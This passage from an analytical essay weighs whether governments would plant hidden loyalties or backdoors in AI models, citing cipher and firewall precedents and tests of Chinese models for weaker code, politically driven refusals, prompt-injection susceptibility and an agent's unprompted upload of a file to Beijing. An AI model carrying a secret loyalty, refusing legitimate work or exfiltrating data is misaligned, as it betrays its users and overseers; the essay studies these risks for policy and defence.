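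They also concede that states are unlikely to sabotage models at present, because the United States and China are not in an urgent race to build artificial general intelligence and because weapons developers don't yet depend on AI. Neither condition is permanent. Like the Pentagon, the People's Liberation Army wants more from these models. *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), reports that the Chinese military has been looking to integrate Chinese language models across its command and intelligence systems.

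### What exposure would cost

If testers proved that one country's most popular coding model wrote weaker code for a rival's government, many customers would drop all of that country's models, including those from uninvolved companies, because they would have no quick way to confirm that the others were safe. The government would lose export income and influence. It would also lose the means of doing this again, since a hidden function is useless in a model that nobody uses.

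Suspicion alone can lose a state customers for its models. Taiwan and Australia barred DeepSeek from government devices in early 2025 on security grounds, although nobody had shown that its models contained a backdoor. A state whose models are already under suspicion has fewer sales left to lose by building in aims against its rivals, but it also has less to gain, because the ministries it would most like to reach are the first to avoid them.

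When a state instead subverts a model that its rival built, the rival's industry suffers the damage, at least until somebody traces the operation to the attacker. In Banerjee and Aarne's scenario, China subverts an American company's agent. The company discovers the problem after nine months, and its customers have to treat everything the agent wrote in that time as compromised. Chinese AI and software companies gain market share.

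*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) reports that outside tests rarely caught a planted loyalty, while monitoring the training data reliably exposed the poisoned samples. A government could therefore feel fairly safe from its rival's testers but would still have to worry about every engineer who had seen the data. The risk of exposure also grows with time, because nobody can take back the evidence once people have downloaded an open-weight model, and later testers will have better tools. If the chance of discovery is 10% a year, it is about 41% over five years (1 − 0.9⁵) and about 65% over ten.

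A government would also have to guess how it would be punished. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) describes this as a significant gap in American strategy, and proposes that the United States commit to specific responses, such as sanctions, if another state steals or sabotages American AI. The United States would keep the detailed plan classified and publish a shorter, vaguer statement for adversaries to read. Without a commitment of this kind, another government may well assume that the response would be mild.

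### Harm to the state's own users

A state's own companies, universities and ministries may run the model it has tampered with. The state could try to make the flaw appear only for the rival, but this is difficult when the targets are a small share of the users.

Suppose a model handles a million requests, 100 of them from the rival's government projects. The hidden function correctly flags 99 of those and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the others. That is still about 1,000 mistakes, so roughly ten out of every eleven flaws affect work that wasn't a target. If half of the other requests come from the state's own country, it damages about 500 pieces of work at home to reach 99 targets.

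A cue that nobody would produce by accident, such as a secret password, would prevent most of these mistakes. But someone would then have to get the password into each target's files, so the operation would again have to handle targets one at a time. The state could instead give its own companies a clean copy of the model, but that would mean telling more people that there is something to avoid, and anyone who obtained both copies could see which weights differed.

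Poisoning a rival's model from outside carries a similar danger. Developers in both countries collect training data from many of the same public websites, so a document meant for an American model may also be used to train a Chinese one. The damage could also spread through distillation, which is training one model on another's outputs. If Chinese companies are distilling American models, as the American agencies allege, a Chinese operation against an American model could damage the Chinese models that copy it.

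Training a hidden aim into a model can also have unintended effects. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. The model began giving hostile answers to questions unrelated to code, sometimes saying that AI should enslave humans. Such answers could expose a flaw that a state wanted to keep hidden. A trigger might make the problem manageable, though. When the researchers tied the flawed code to a trigger, the hostile answers appeared mostly when the trigger was present.

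An aim that works as planned may outlast its purpose, because governments change and rivals become partners while the old weights stay in use. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* lists experiments in which hidden behaviour persisted through safety training, and others in which one model's traits passed to another through filtered training data. But distillation can also lose a trait, as it did with DeepSeek's answer about the Uyghur camps. A state therefore risks finding the aim missing from a later model where it wanted it, or present in one that its own army had adopted.

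### Cheaper ways to the same end

With ordinary hacking, a state can choose its target and timing and stop if a crisis ends, whereas a hidden aim in a released model operates wherever people run the model. The operatives Banerjee and Aarne describe turn to models because breaking into systems separately is slow, but AI speeds that up too. The assessment warns that AI tools could let moderately skilled groups carry out attacks that used to require a state's resources, and states can use the same tools.

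If a rival's users reach a model through a service that the state can control, officials don't need to change the model's weights. They can have the company add an instruction for certain customers and delete it a week later, or demand the records if they only want to read what people type. A navy that wants its planning model to treat a certain country as the enemy can write that in the model's instructions.

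So building an aim into a model's weights is worthwhile for a government mainly when its rival runs the model on its own computers, where the government can't reach it and ordinary hacking would be difficult. Isolated military and government networks meet these conditions, but buyers for those networks also have the most reason to inspect a model first and are the least likely to accept a foreign one.

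These considerations apply very unevenly to the four cases that people tend to lump together:

| | What the state gains | Cost of exposure | Harm to its own side | Likely substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Openly national military model** | Better weapons and planning | Small, because the purpose is no secret | Mistakes in combat, or unwanted escalation | Conventional software, or instructions to a general model |
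| **Hidden function in a model the rival adopts** | Many targets through one product | Lost exports and trust, possibly for a whole industry | High if people at home use the same model | Hacking, or instructions in a hosted service |
| **Sabotage of a rival's own model** | Delay to the rival's project | Sanctions or retaliation | Flaws that return through shared data or distillation | Cyberattacks on data centres |
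| **State-directed political content** | Influence over what people read | Modest, because anyone can ask the model and see | Worse information for the state's own citizens | Filters and instructions |

A military model built openly for one country carries few of these risks. Its users know which country it serves, nobody exports it to the enemy, and rivals probably assume it exists. Its main risk is that it fails the people who rely on it. For example, a targeting model could confuse two kinds of ship, and making its purpose public doesn't reduce that danger.

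Political content also carries little risk for a government that puts control at home first, because it may accept losing some foreign buyers who dislike the model's answers and pick another model. A hidden function doesn't drive buyers away while it stays hidden, but once it is discovered, they can all react at once.

My guess is that most governments would at present lose more than they gained by hiding a function in a mass-market model. I'm not confident in this, since the answer could be different for a state that is close to war, has few exports to lose, or has found one especially valuable target. A government can also misjudge its own interests, or leave the decision to an intelligence agency that won't bear the losses of the country's software companies.

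### Could the fear of subversion slow the race?

The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, argues in its May 2026 paper *AI Deterrence by Betrayal* that this danger could promote stability. "Betrayal" here means that an AI system acts against the people it is supposed to work for. According to the Center's *The Pope's Encyclical & AI Betrayal Could Deter Reckless AI Use*, this might happen because an adversary covertly changed the system's loyalties, because an adversary openly took it over, or because of an accident in training. *AI Deterrence by Betrayal* deals with the two deliberate causes.

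The argument is roughly that the risk of betrayal by AI makes everyone move more carefully, without a treaty. Many actors have a reason to cause such betrayal. A state might want its enemy's autonomous weapons to turn on their own side, and a programmer who had lost his job to AI might want revenge. Sabotage takes few resources, and developers can't reliably prevent it, because they train on a large fraction of the internet and run complicated software that is bound to have security holes. Leaders who understand this will hesitate to give AI control over anything important. Developers will be slower to hand their research to AI, since a disloyal model could pass its disloyalty to a more capable successor.

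Fear of betrayal has one advantage over open sabotage as a deterrent, which is that it only requires the rival to doubt its own models, and nobody has to watch the rival's progress. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), says that plans to stop dangerous projects by force depend on outsiders being able to recognise some stage of progress in time to intervene. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* also discusses this difficulty, and argues that nothing today compares with the nuclear deterrence of the Cold War.

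But deterrence normally requires the target to believe that it can avoid harm by complying. As the economist Thomas Schelling pointed out in *Arms and Influence* (1966), a threat to shoot a man if he takes another step works only if he believes that he'll be safe if he stops. When a model already contains a backdoor, the victim can't become safe by slowing down, because the attacker may use the backdoor anyway. Betrayal of this kind deters carelessness, as burglary deters people from leaving their doors unlocked. A government might respond by spending more on security and insisting on domestic models, without slowing down.

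Competition can also lead a government to use a model despite the risk of betrayal. Suppose leaders think there is a 2% chance of a betrayal in which they would lose 1,000 units, an expected loss of 20. If using the model gains them 15, they will wait. If a rival has started using its own model and they would now lose another 25 by staying behind, using theirs is worth 40, and they will go ahead even though they fear betrayal as much as before.

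The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Research Roundup* (2026) says that the danger of corruption tends to make operators more careful, but gives no cases. The Pentagon recently warned of hidden biases or backdoors in Claude but still approved other companies' models, which suggests otherwise. That warning may not have been sincere, though, and real fear might have made the Pentagon more careful. A proven betrayal that caused serious casualties would probably make operators more careful.

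Welcoming the effect is also risky, because officials who come to believe that subverting a rival's models keeps the peace have a respectable reason to do it. The rival's generals might then discover a backdoor in their command system during a crisis. They could switch the system off, or they could decide that an attack was about to begin.

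## Hidden functions governments have put in technology used by rivals

Governments have several times hidden a function in a product their rivals relied on. These cases are better evidence of governments' willingness to do this than any estimate of what they would gain or lose. Cipher machines, firewalls, factory controllers and pagers are much simpler than AI models, but the officials who approved these operations also had to weigh secrecy, exposure and harm to bystanders.

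### Crypto AG

From the 1950s, American intelligence had a secret arrangement with Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines. The arrangement began as a "handshake deal" between the company's founder, Boris Hagelin, and the American codebreaker William Friedman, according to the National Security Archive. The CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, later bought the company. Crypto Museum dates their joint ownership from June 1970 and the CIA's sole ownership from June 1994.

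The company sold foreign customers "weak" machines, whose encryption the two agencies could feasibly break. The operation reached more than 100 countries, and *The intelligence coup of the century* (Miller, 2020) reported that the CIA read the messages of allies as well as adversaries. Washington's main rivals, the Soviet Union and China, never bought the machines.

The secret lasted about half a century, though people suspected it much earlier. The best official account is *Fall Crypto AG* (2020) by GPDel, the Swiss parliamentary delegation that oversees the intelligence services. In 1977 Crypto AG's former head of research told the Swiss federal police that German and American intelligence owned the company and ordered the weaknesses in its machines. The army's signals office didn't obtain a suitable foreign machine until 1982. A year later it reported that it could neither prove nor refute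 the charge, although the circuits didn't match the user manual. Iran later held a Crypto salesman, Hans Bühler, for nine months on suspicion of spying. When Swiss police questioned him and 20 others in 1994, only two people could describe any tampering. Switzerland's foreign intelligence service had known since 1993 that foreign agencies owned the company, but it kept this from the country's political leaders. The police gave up without finding out who owned the company.

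The operation became public in February 2020, after journalists obtained the CIA's internal history of it. GPDel had no doubt that the document was authentic, though it contains errors in some Swiss details. The ownership and the weak machines are therefore about as well proven as a secret operation can be.

Exposure did very little harm to the United States. Several customers suspended their contracts after Bühler's arrest, but Iran soon resumed buying. The CIA's historians noted, in a passage reprinted by the Daily Herald, that foreign governments "were paying good money to the U.S. and West Germany". The Swiss government's measures affected firms in Switzerland rather than the CIA. After a cabinet meeting in December 2019, the economics ministry decided to suspend the general export licences of the company's successors, apparently to avoid bad press, and in June 2020 the government put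 off deciding on their individual applications.

No arms control treaty covered the operation, but the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations of 1961 makes an embassy's official correspondence inviolable. Both owners had joined the convention by 1972 and kept reading diplomatic cables afterwards, which may well have violated it.

### Dual_EC_DRBG and Juniper

The US National Security Agency (NSA) designed Dual_EC_DRBG, a method for producing the random numbers that encryption keys depend on. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), another US agency, published it as a standard in 2006. For years the public documents did not name the designer, but *Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) traces the method to the NSA through emails and later statements from NIST.

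The method keeps a secret number s and uses two public points, P and Q, on a mathematical curve. Multiplying a point by a whole number is easy, and nobody knows a practical way to undo it. At each step,

output = x(s × Q), without its first 16 bits

next s = x(s × P)

where x( ) takes a point's horizontal coordinate. Suppose whoever chose the points knows a number d for which P = d × Q. Then

d × (s × Q) = s × (d × Q) = s × P

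An eavesdropper who knows d and sees one output can try all 65,536 possibilities for the missing bits and multiply each resulting point by d to find the next s. The eavesdropper can then predict every later "random" number. As far as anyone has shown, the output reveals nothing to someone who doesn't know d.

The algorithm exposed everyone who used it, in any country including the United States, to whoever held d. RSA Security, an American company, made it the default in a widely used software library. Reuters reported in 2013 that RSA had done so as part of a deal in which the NSA paid it $10 million.

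The possibility of a backdoor was publicly known for most of the standard's life. Two Microsoft researchers explained the attack at a conference in August 2007, but NIST refused to withdraw the algorithm because it had no evidence that anyone knew the secret number d. In September 2013 newspapers reported that classified memos leaked by Edward Snowden indicated that the NSA had engineered the weakness. NIST (2014) then removed the algorithm, citing its own evaluation and the lack of public confidence. It is proven that the NSA wrote the algorithm and that anyone who knows d can exploit it. The memos and the NSA's conduct strongly suggest, but don't prove, that the agency kept d. In 2004 a NIST cryptographer asked where Q came from, and a colleague replied that the NSA had "kyboshed" the idea of generating it in a way that would have made d much harder to know.

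No treaty forbade states from proposing deliberately weak standards, and the main harm to the United States from Dual_EC was a loss of trust. In 2017, according to Reuters, experts from allied countries resisted two new NSA ciphers at the International Organization for Standardization, partly because they remembered Dual_EC.

Dual_EC's design also helped someone else attack an American product. In 2008 the network equipment maker Juniper added Dual_EC to its NetScreen firewalls, using its own Q. *Where Did I Leave My Keys?* (Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues, 2018) reconstructs the attack from dozens of versions of the software. In 2012 an intruder replaced Juniper's Q with another and adjusted the built-in self-test to match, so whoever knew the new d could decrypt customers' traffic. Juniper announced in December 2015 that it had found unauthorized code. No test of the output could have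 revealed the swap, because the numbers looked just as random as before. Juniper had claimed that a second generator protected its customers, but a programming error kept that generator from ever running in the default setup. An accredited laboratory had certified the product without noticing the error.

It is less certain who made the change. Juniper Networks (2020) blamed a "sophisticated nation-state hacking unit" in a letter to Senator Ron Wyden, and denied that Dual_EC had caused or aided the intrusion. That may be true of the break-in itself, but changing one constant could expose customers' traffic only because Dual_EC was in the product. Bloomberg's *Juniper Breach Mystery Starts to Clear With New Details on Hackers* (2021) attributed the change to APT 5, a group linked to the Chinese government, citing two people involved in Juniper's investigation and an internal document. China's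 foreign ministry objected to attribution without conclusive evidence. Bloomberg's sources also alleged that the Pentagon had made Dual_EC a condition of some contracts. Juniper has admitted only that a customer asked for it, as CyberScoop reported. No victims other than Juniper have come forward, and no state is known to have been penalized for the change.

### Stuxnet

Stuxnet was a computer worm that damaged centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's main uranium enrichment plant. Neither the United States nor Israel has officially admitted making it. The journalist David Sanger reported in 2012, based on interviews with unnamed officials, that the two had built it together under President Bush and that President Obama had continued the programme. Most specialists accept this account, but the public evidence consists of journalism and technical analysis.

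The worm altered the programs on Siemens controllers that set the speed of the centrifuge motors. According to the security company Symantec, it raised the motors' frequency from about 1,064 hertz to 1,410, later dropped it to 2 hertz, and hid the added code from engineers who inspected the controller. The worm spread to about 100,000 computers, most of them in Iran, but it tampered with controllers only where it found a particular arrangement of equipment and did little on other computers.

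A small security company in Belarus found the Stuxnet malware in June 2010 while investigating an Iranian customer's computers, which kept restarting. Symantec later traced an early version to November 2007, so the malware had gone unidentified for at least two and a half years. Outside analysts estimated from inspectors' data that Stuxnet had destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges.

The United Nations Charter bans the use of force between states, and the *Tallinn Manual* (2013), an unofficial study of how international law applies to cyber operations, classes Stuxnet as a use of force. The suspected attackers faced no sanctions, but anyone could study and reuse their code. The United States later charged Iranians over attacks on American banks between 2011 and 2013, which many people read as revenge for Stuxnet. That reading is plausible but unproven.

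### The Lebanon pagers

On 17 September 2024, thousands of pagers belonging to members of Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group and political party, exploded at almost the same moment. The group's walkie-talkies exploded the next day. Israel was responsible, and in November the office of its prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, confirmed that he had approved the pager attack.

Israeli intelligence had pagers made with a small sheet of explosive inside the battery pack and sold them through a Hungarian company under a Taiwanese brand. Hezbollah was the target, but the explosions also hit families, bystanders and medical workers. Lebanese authorities counted at least 37 dead and about 3,000 injured over two days.

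Hezbollah had owned the pagers for some months, and Reuters reported that the group had put them through airport scanners and found nothing. The Washington Post reported that the first radios reached Lebanon in 2015, and that for nine years Israel used them only to eavesdrop. Both secrets came out because Israel chose to detonate the devices.

United Nations human rights experts condemned the pager attack as unlawful, but no major power imposed sanctions over it. Israel had joined a treaty protocol on mines and booby-traps that bans harmless-looking portable objects built to contain explosives. Lawyers disagree about whether working pagers fall under the ban. If they do, the attack was a fairly direct breach of the protocol by a state that must have known its responsibility would be obvious.

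### How far the cases carry over to AI models

Each of these operations hid a fixed function, so they are evidence about backdoors but only weak evidence about AI models that choose how to pursue an aim. An official who would approve a deliberately weakened cipher might refuse to approve a model secretly loyal to his government, because nobody could tell him in advance what the model would do.

An AI model is also easier to study than a cipher machine was, at least if its weights are public. The Swiss army needed years to get one suspect machine, while anyone can download an open-weight model and keep testing it. But access alone doesn't show whether there is a backdoor. NIST published P and Q in its standard, and no outsider has ever computed d. The Microsoft researchers could prove that a backdoor was possible because the algorithm consisted of a few lines of mathematics, and nobody can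 reduce a model's billions of weights to something that short. Outsiders can examine even less of a hosted model, because the company keeps the weights.

A cipher's behaviour is more predictable than a model's. Someone who knows d succeeds every time, while a trained tendency only makes an outcome more likely. If a tampered model writes a flaw into 60% of the programs it is meant to sabotage, and reviewers catch half of those flaws, 30% of the programs end up with an undetected flaw. A spy agency with thousands of targets might be satisfied with that rate, but it would be useless for an attack that has to work everywhere in the same minute, like the one in Lebanon. Exploiting a software flaw also requires no secret like d, so any hacker who finds the flaw can use it, including the rival's other enemies.

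The same unpredictability makes it easier for a government to hide tampering. Swiss engineers examining a cipher machine directly couldn't tell tampering from a discrepancy in the paperwork, and suspicious behaviour in a language model has many more innocent explanations.

Hezbollah's radios were in place for nine years, but companies replace their AI models within months. A function planted for use in a crisis would probably be gone before the crisis came, especially if the buyer, like the Pentagon, wants the newest models quickly. A state that secretly controlled the developer could plant the function again in each new version, but more engineers would have to know about it. Code written by a model can also stay in use long after the model is replaced.

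Front companies would be harder to arrange for AI models. Crypto AG benefited from Swiss neutrality, and GPDel warns that this neutrality gives foreign agencies an interest in working behind Swiss firms. Buyers of a Chinese or American model generally know where it comes from, and a company with the data centres to train a leading model from scratch can't easily hide its backers. A front company that fine-tuned somebody else's open-weight model would be far cheaper. It would most likely fool customers like Crypto AG's, which were smaller states without the expertise to build their own systems.

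States caught hiding functions in products have mostly escaped serious punishment, so exposure may do a government less harm than a cautious official would assume. This weakens the argument that fear of exposure would deter governments from building aims against their rivals into AI models. But the United States wasn't relying on Crypto AG's reputation to build an export industry, and a government whose AI companies depend on foreign customers would have more to lose.

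### What the known cases leave out

These cases are a sample of the operations that somebody discovered, and nobody knows what share of all such operations becomes public. Five known operations, counting the Juniper swap separately, could mean a total of 10 if half become public or 100 if one in twenty does.

The public record also depends a good deal on luck. GPDel called it fortunate that the Swiss files on Crypto AG had survived, because between 2011 and 2014 the intelligence service was still destroying documents from its dealings with foreign partners. According to Bloomberg, the NSA told Senator Wyden's staff in 2018 that it had written a "lessons learned" report on Dual_EC, but later said it couldn't find the report. Schneier on Security's *The NSA is Refusing to Disclose its Policy on Backdooring Commercial Products* (2020) reports that the agency won't reveal its current rules on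 backdoors either.

We can't tell how willing governments are without also counting the plans they rejected. These leave little trace, because they have no victims and give investigators nothing to find. One became public in 2009, when The New York Times reported that American officials had considered hacking Saddam Hussein's bank accounts to freeze them before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, but had held back for fear of wider financial damage. The BND's exit from Crypto AG in 1993 was a partial refusal, made because the Germans thought the risk of exposure had grown too great. The CIA evidently judged the same facts differently, because it bought the BND's shares and carried on.

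The sample is also skewed by country. The best-documented operations here are American, West German and Israeli, partly because journalists in those countries can obtain and publish leaked files. No leak comparable to the Snowden archive has come out of Russia or China. Outsiders usually learn of those countries' operations from the victims, as when an American company found a backdoor in SolarWinds' software updates in 2020 and the US government blamed Russian intelligence. A count of exposed cases would therefore understate how often the more secretive governments run such operations.

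## What tests of current models have found

Some governments have hidden functions in products their rivals bought. Since 2025, security companies, AI developers and a US government laboratory have looked for signs that any government has done the same to language models already in use. They have mostly tested Chinese models, which anyone can download and which American companies are adopting. Nearly all of the testers sell a competing product or a remedy, or work for a rival government, so it matters how each one got its numbers.

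### Code for an American customer

Booz Allen Hamilton, a consultancy that works for the US military and other agencies, gave coding tasks to four Chinese models and one American model in May 2026. *What's in America's Code?* (2026) reports more than 2,800 trials. The researchers kept the task the same and changed a phrase in the standing instruction, which described the model either as a helpful assistant that generates code or as one that generates code "for a United States federal agency". They then scored the programs for flaws that an attacker could exploit. Separately, they counted how often each model refused to help American agencies with work that Beijing would dislike, such as an FBI app for Chinese whistleblowers.

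| Model | Change in vulnerability score for a US agency | Refusals of China-related US government tasks |
|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3-Coder** (Alibaba) | +130% | 54% |
| **MiniMax M2.5** | +20% | 80% |
| **DeepSeek V4-Pro** | +5% | 8% |
| **Kimi K2.5** (Moonshot) | 0% | 32% |
| **Claude Opus 4.6** (Anthropic) | −18% | 2% |

Qwen3-Coder's score more than doubled, but the other three Chinese models' scores changed much less or not at all. Kimi K2.5 had the lowest vulnerability score of all five models, including Claude. Moonshot, which makes Kimi, has to follow the same Chinese content rules as Alibaba, which makes Qwen, so neither the rules nor the country of origin is enough to explain Qwen3-Coder's increase.

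The 130% figure also compares prompts that mention an American agency with prompts that mention no customer. The technical appendix to Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* lists a prompt about a Chinese central government agency, but Booz Allen hasn't published the vulnerability scores for that prompt. If Qwen3-Coder's code is just as vulnerable when the customer is a Chinese agency, the finding has more to do with government work than with America. The model might, for instance, have learned to associate government software with old-fashioned code.

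Claude's result shows why the missing number matters. Claude, an American model, writes safer code for the American government than for everyone else, as an analyst in Beijing could point out. The most likely reason is that the word "federal" appears alongside strict security standards in Claude's training data, which has nothing to do with loyalty. If so, we shouldn't treat the same comparison as a sign of disloyalty when Qwen3-Coder's score moves in the opposite direction.

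The sample is also smaller than it looks. Booz Allen scored only 1,016 of the 3,389 runs counted in the appendix for vulnerabilities, or about 200 per model, spread over several tasks, 27 customer phrases and two languages. It attributes the missing runs to refusals, but the five refusal rates in the table average only 35%, so there was probably another reason as well (an audit of existing code, for example, produces no new program to score). The researchers repeated key tests up to 15 times, but they don't give a margin of error for the 130% figure or the number of runs behind it. With 15 runs, a few programs with many vulnerabilities could raise the average substantially.

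The refusal test was better controlled because the researchers wrote nine pairs of tasks that differed mainly in the country concerned. In one pair, the model had to build a tool for detecting a state hacking group, which was China's Volt Typhoon in one version and Russia's Cozy Bear in the other. If a model helps against Russia but refuses to help against China, a general objection to American government work doesn't explain the refusal. Booz Allen reports that the Chinese models showed this pattern "in all cases", which is hard to reconcile with refusal rates as low as 8%. Two other tasks, the whistleblower app and a messaging app for the Uyghur diaspora, had no Russian version. The main report also mentions a Russian defence contractor among the customers, but the appendix's list of personas doesn't include one.

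Some of the models print their reasoning before they answer, and one example from MiniMax suggests how code could get worse without anyone intending it. In its reasoning about a task on air defence and missile telemetry, MiniMax quoted a rule against helping with warfare, then wrote the code anyway. The program tried to load six software libraries that don't exist. The rule doesn't mention America or any other country, so the bad code may just have come from training that pushed the model both to refuse and to help.

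Booz Allen wrote that "we do not have proof" that anyone introduced the flaws on purpose, and called the results a snapshot from a single experiment. It still recommended banning the Chinese models from government and critical infrastructure. Help Net Security points out that the firm sells AI evaluation, which would be in greater demand if the government took this advice. The four Chinese developers didn't answer questions from Fox News.

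Hirundo, a company that modifies AI models, made the comparison that Booz Allen left out by asking Qwen3-Coder to write the same app for a US defence contractor and for a Chinese one (Luria, 2026, *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing’s Adversaries. We Fixed It*). The Russian news report *ИИ-модель Alibaba создавала уязвимый код для США чаще, чем для Китая* (2026) gives the share of vulnerable apps as 70% for the American contractor and 59% for the Chinese one, a relative difference of 19%. Even when the model was asked for secure code, the American contractor's apps were 27% more likely to be hackable than a neutral customer's. When the customer was a democracy group in Hong Kong, the chance of a flaw that exposed each user's private data to all the others rose by 28%.

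Hirundo then altered the weights to remove the model's alignment with the Communist Party. All three gaps disappeared, and the altered model built working apps on ten other tasks as often as the original. This is decent evidence that the weights caused the gaps. It also suggests that the weaker code came from political training, because a separately planted backdoor would have had a fair chance of surviving the change. But Hirundo sells this kind of alteration and chose which tests to report. As of 1 November, nobody else had replicated the result and the Qwen team hadn't replied, according to *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026).

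The apps Qwen3-Coder wrote for Chinese contractors could be hacked in 59% of cases. If Alibaba or the Chinese state had designed the model to protect those contractors, the design mostly failed.

### Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong

An earlier study found that the names of groups and places could make a model's code less secure. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the American security company CrowdStrike, tested DeepSeek-R1 on 50 coding tasks. It combined each task with 121 descriptions of the customer and ran every combination five times, for 30,250 answers per model. Another language model graded the security of each program from 1 to 5. A person scored 85 of the answers to check the grader, which identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy.

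DeepSeek-R1 wrote programs with severe flaws 19% of the time when the instruction contained no politically sensitive phrase, and 27.2% of the time when it mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet. In another test, researchers asked for a website for a Uyghur community. The model produced a complete app with a login page, but the app never checked whether visitors had logged in, so anybody could open the administrator's panel. The researchers repeated this test several times and found severe flaws every time. Websites for a football fan club had much milder flaws.

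The 27.2% figure for Tibet is the most dramatic one CrowdStrike reported, and it probably overstates the effect. CrowdStrike collected 250 answers for each description of a customer (50 tasks × 5), so chance alone could move the figure about 5.5 percentage points either way. It also tested 121 descriptions, and the highest score among that many is usually partly due to luck. The broader pattern is more convincing, because CrowdStrike found significantly weaker code for mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China has banned.

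These are people the Communist Party regards as enemies at home. CrowdStrike's list also included customers "based in the USA", but the company doesn't name them among the descriptions that made the code significantly worse. So DeepSeek-R1 apparently treated some people worse, without this amounting to an aim against a rival country.

CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained the model to write insecure code. It suggested that political training taught the model to associate certain names with something bad, and that this association then affected its programming. Betley and colleagues had seen a similar effect in the opposite direction, from flawed code to hostile opinions. CrowdStrike's explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it on DeepSeek's training data.

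DeepSeek-R1 also declined to write code for Falun Gong 45% of the time, in some cases even though its reasoning already contained a detailed plan for the program. CrowdStrike ran a downloaded copy of the model without filters, so the refusals must have come from the weights.

### Political answers, language by language

The US government does its own testing at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that has since been renamed, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. In September 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the DeepSeek models did badly, though most of the results aren't relevant to hidden aims.

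The evaluators planted malicious instructions in material that AI agents would read while working. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as agents running on leading American models to obey them, for example by sending out users' passwords in a simulation. With a common trick for getting around safeguards, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. But anyone who finds these weaknesses can use them, including American intelligence, and a state that wanted private access to its rival's systems would be unlikely to choose weaknesses that others could also use. A company that had spent less on safety would produce the same results.

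Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* describes a test using 190 open questions about China's history, politics and foreign relations. The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Communist Party narratives as the American ones, though the absolute rates were fairly low. Ticong's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (2025) reports rates of 5% in English and 12% in Chinese for V3.1, the newest of the three DeepSeek models tested, against 2% to 3% for American models.

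CAISI later ran a larger set of questions in four languages on Kimi K2 Thinking, another Moonshot model. The model agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese and 7% in English, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*. It agreed with very few in Spanish and Arabic. We'd expect that pattern from a company that trained its model to satisfy Chinese regulators. If somebody had wanted to win over foreigners, the slant should have been at least as strong in their languages.

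CAISI also has a side in the rivalry between the countries whose models it compares. When it published the DeepSeek results, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called them an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI". This is a reason to prefer measurements that other people can repeat. CAISI took at least one useful precaution in its later evaluation of DeepSeek V4. According to NIST, it committed to a set of benchmarks before seeing the results, so it couldn't pick the ones that made the model look worst.

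It is less clear whether the slant carries over when a company builds a new model from a Chinese one. CTGT, a San Francisco company, trained a model on the outputs of DeepSeek V4 Flash and compared the two in July 2026. It used 152 pairs of prompts, each with one question about China and a similar one about something else, and had AI models from four American companies judge the answers. Semafor reported that the new model didn't inherit DeepSeek's refusals or whitewashing.

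CrowdStrike, though, had tested a smaller model that DeepSeek distilled from R1, and found that it was often more biased than the original. The two results don't strictly conflict, since CTGT tested political answers and CrowdStrike tested the security of code. The training data may also have differed. CTGT designed its model for financial work, and a student model trained mostly on its teacher's financial answers will see few examples of how the teacher avoids topics such as Tiananmen Square. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues showed that a student can pick up a teacher's traits even from unrelated data, but mainly when both started from the same base model. CTGT tested only one pair of models and couldn't explain why the censorship had disappeared, so its result doesn't give buyers enough reason to assume that distillation always removes a teacher's biases.

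### The upload to Beijing

Cohere found that an Alibaba model tried to upload a file to Beijing, which looks more like espionage than any of the results so far. IBTimes UK's *Alibaba AI Model Secretly Tried To Send Data To Beijing Server* reports that the model first examined the computer it was running on.

Cohere put the frequency of the behaviour at fewer than one in 100,000 actions. At that rate, a tester who watched 10,000 actions would have at least a 90% chance of missing it. Even if the rate were as high as one in 100,000, the tester would need to watch about 300,000 actions to have a 95% chance of seeing it. Cohere calculated that there could be up to 100 attempts a week on a service that handles 10 million actions in that time.

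To find out why the upload happened, Cohere gave the model the beginning of a network command and had the model complete it. Some of the addresses it supplied belonged to Alibaba. This shows which addresses were common in the model's training, but the test would have been more informative if Cohere had also run it on an American model, which might well have supplied one of Amazon's. Cohere maintains that the original upload happened without such prompting.

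Some independent evidence supports the view that the model picked up the habit in Alibaba's practice environments. Colville, in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, reviewed Chinese developers' technical papers and found agents that had exploited network access in their test environments and occasionally crashed the company's own systems. The upload was also useless for spying, since it contained only placeholder text and apparently happened at random. That would change if somebody found a condition that made the upload frequent or made the model send something worth stealing.

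Cohere competes with Alibaba, which is a reason to be careful with Cohere's account. But after other developers asked for more evidence, it published the raw records and a script for reproducing the behaviour. According to The Indian Express, one researcher who reviewed the records concluded that Qwen can invent suspicious web addresses, but found no evidence that Alibaba had planted a backdoor.

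### Chinese warnings about American tools

Chinese officials have similar fears. The Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, warned in July 2025 that foreign chips, devices and software might contain backdoors planted at the design stage. In August 2025 it warned about poisoned training data, and cited research in which making 0.01% of the training text false increased a model's harmful output by 11.2%. Given what the NSA and the CIA have done with encryption, these fears are reasonable. But neither warning included a test of a particular American model, with prompts and numbers that an outsider could check.

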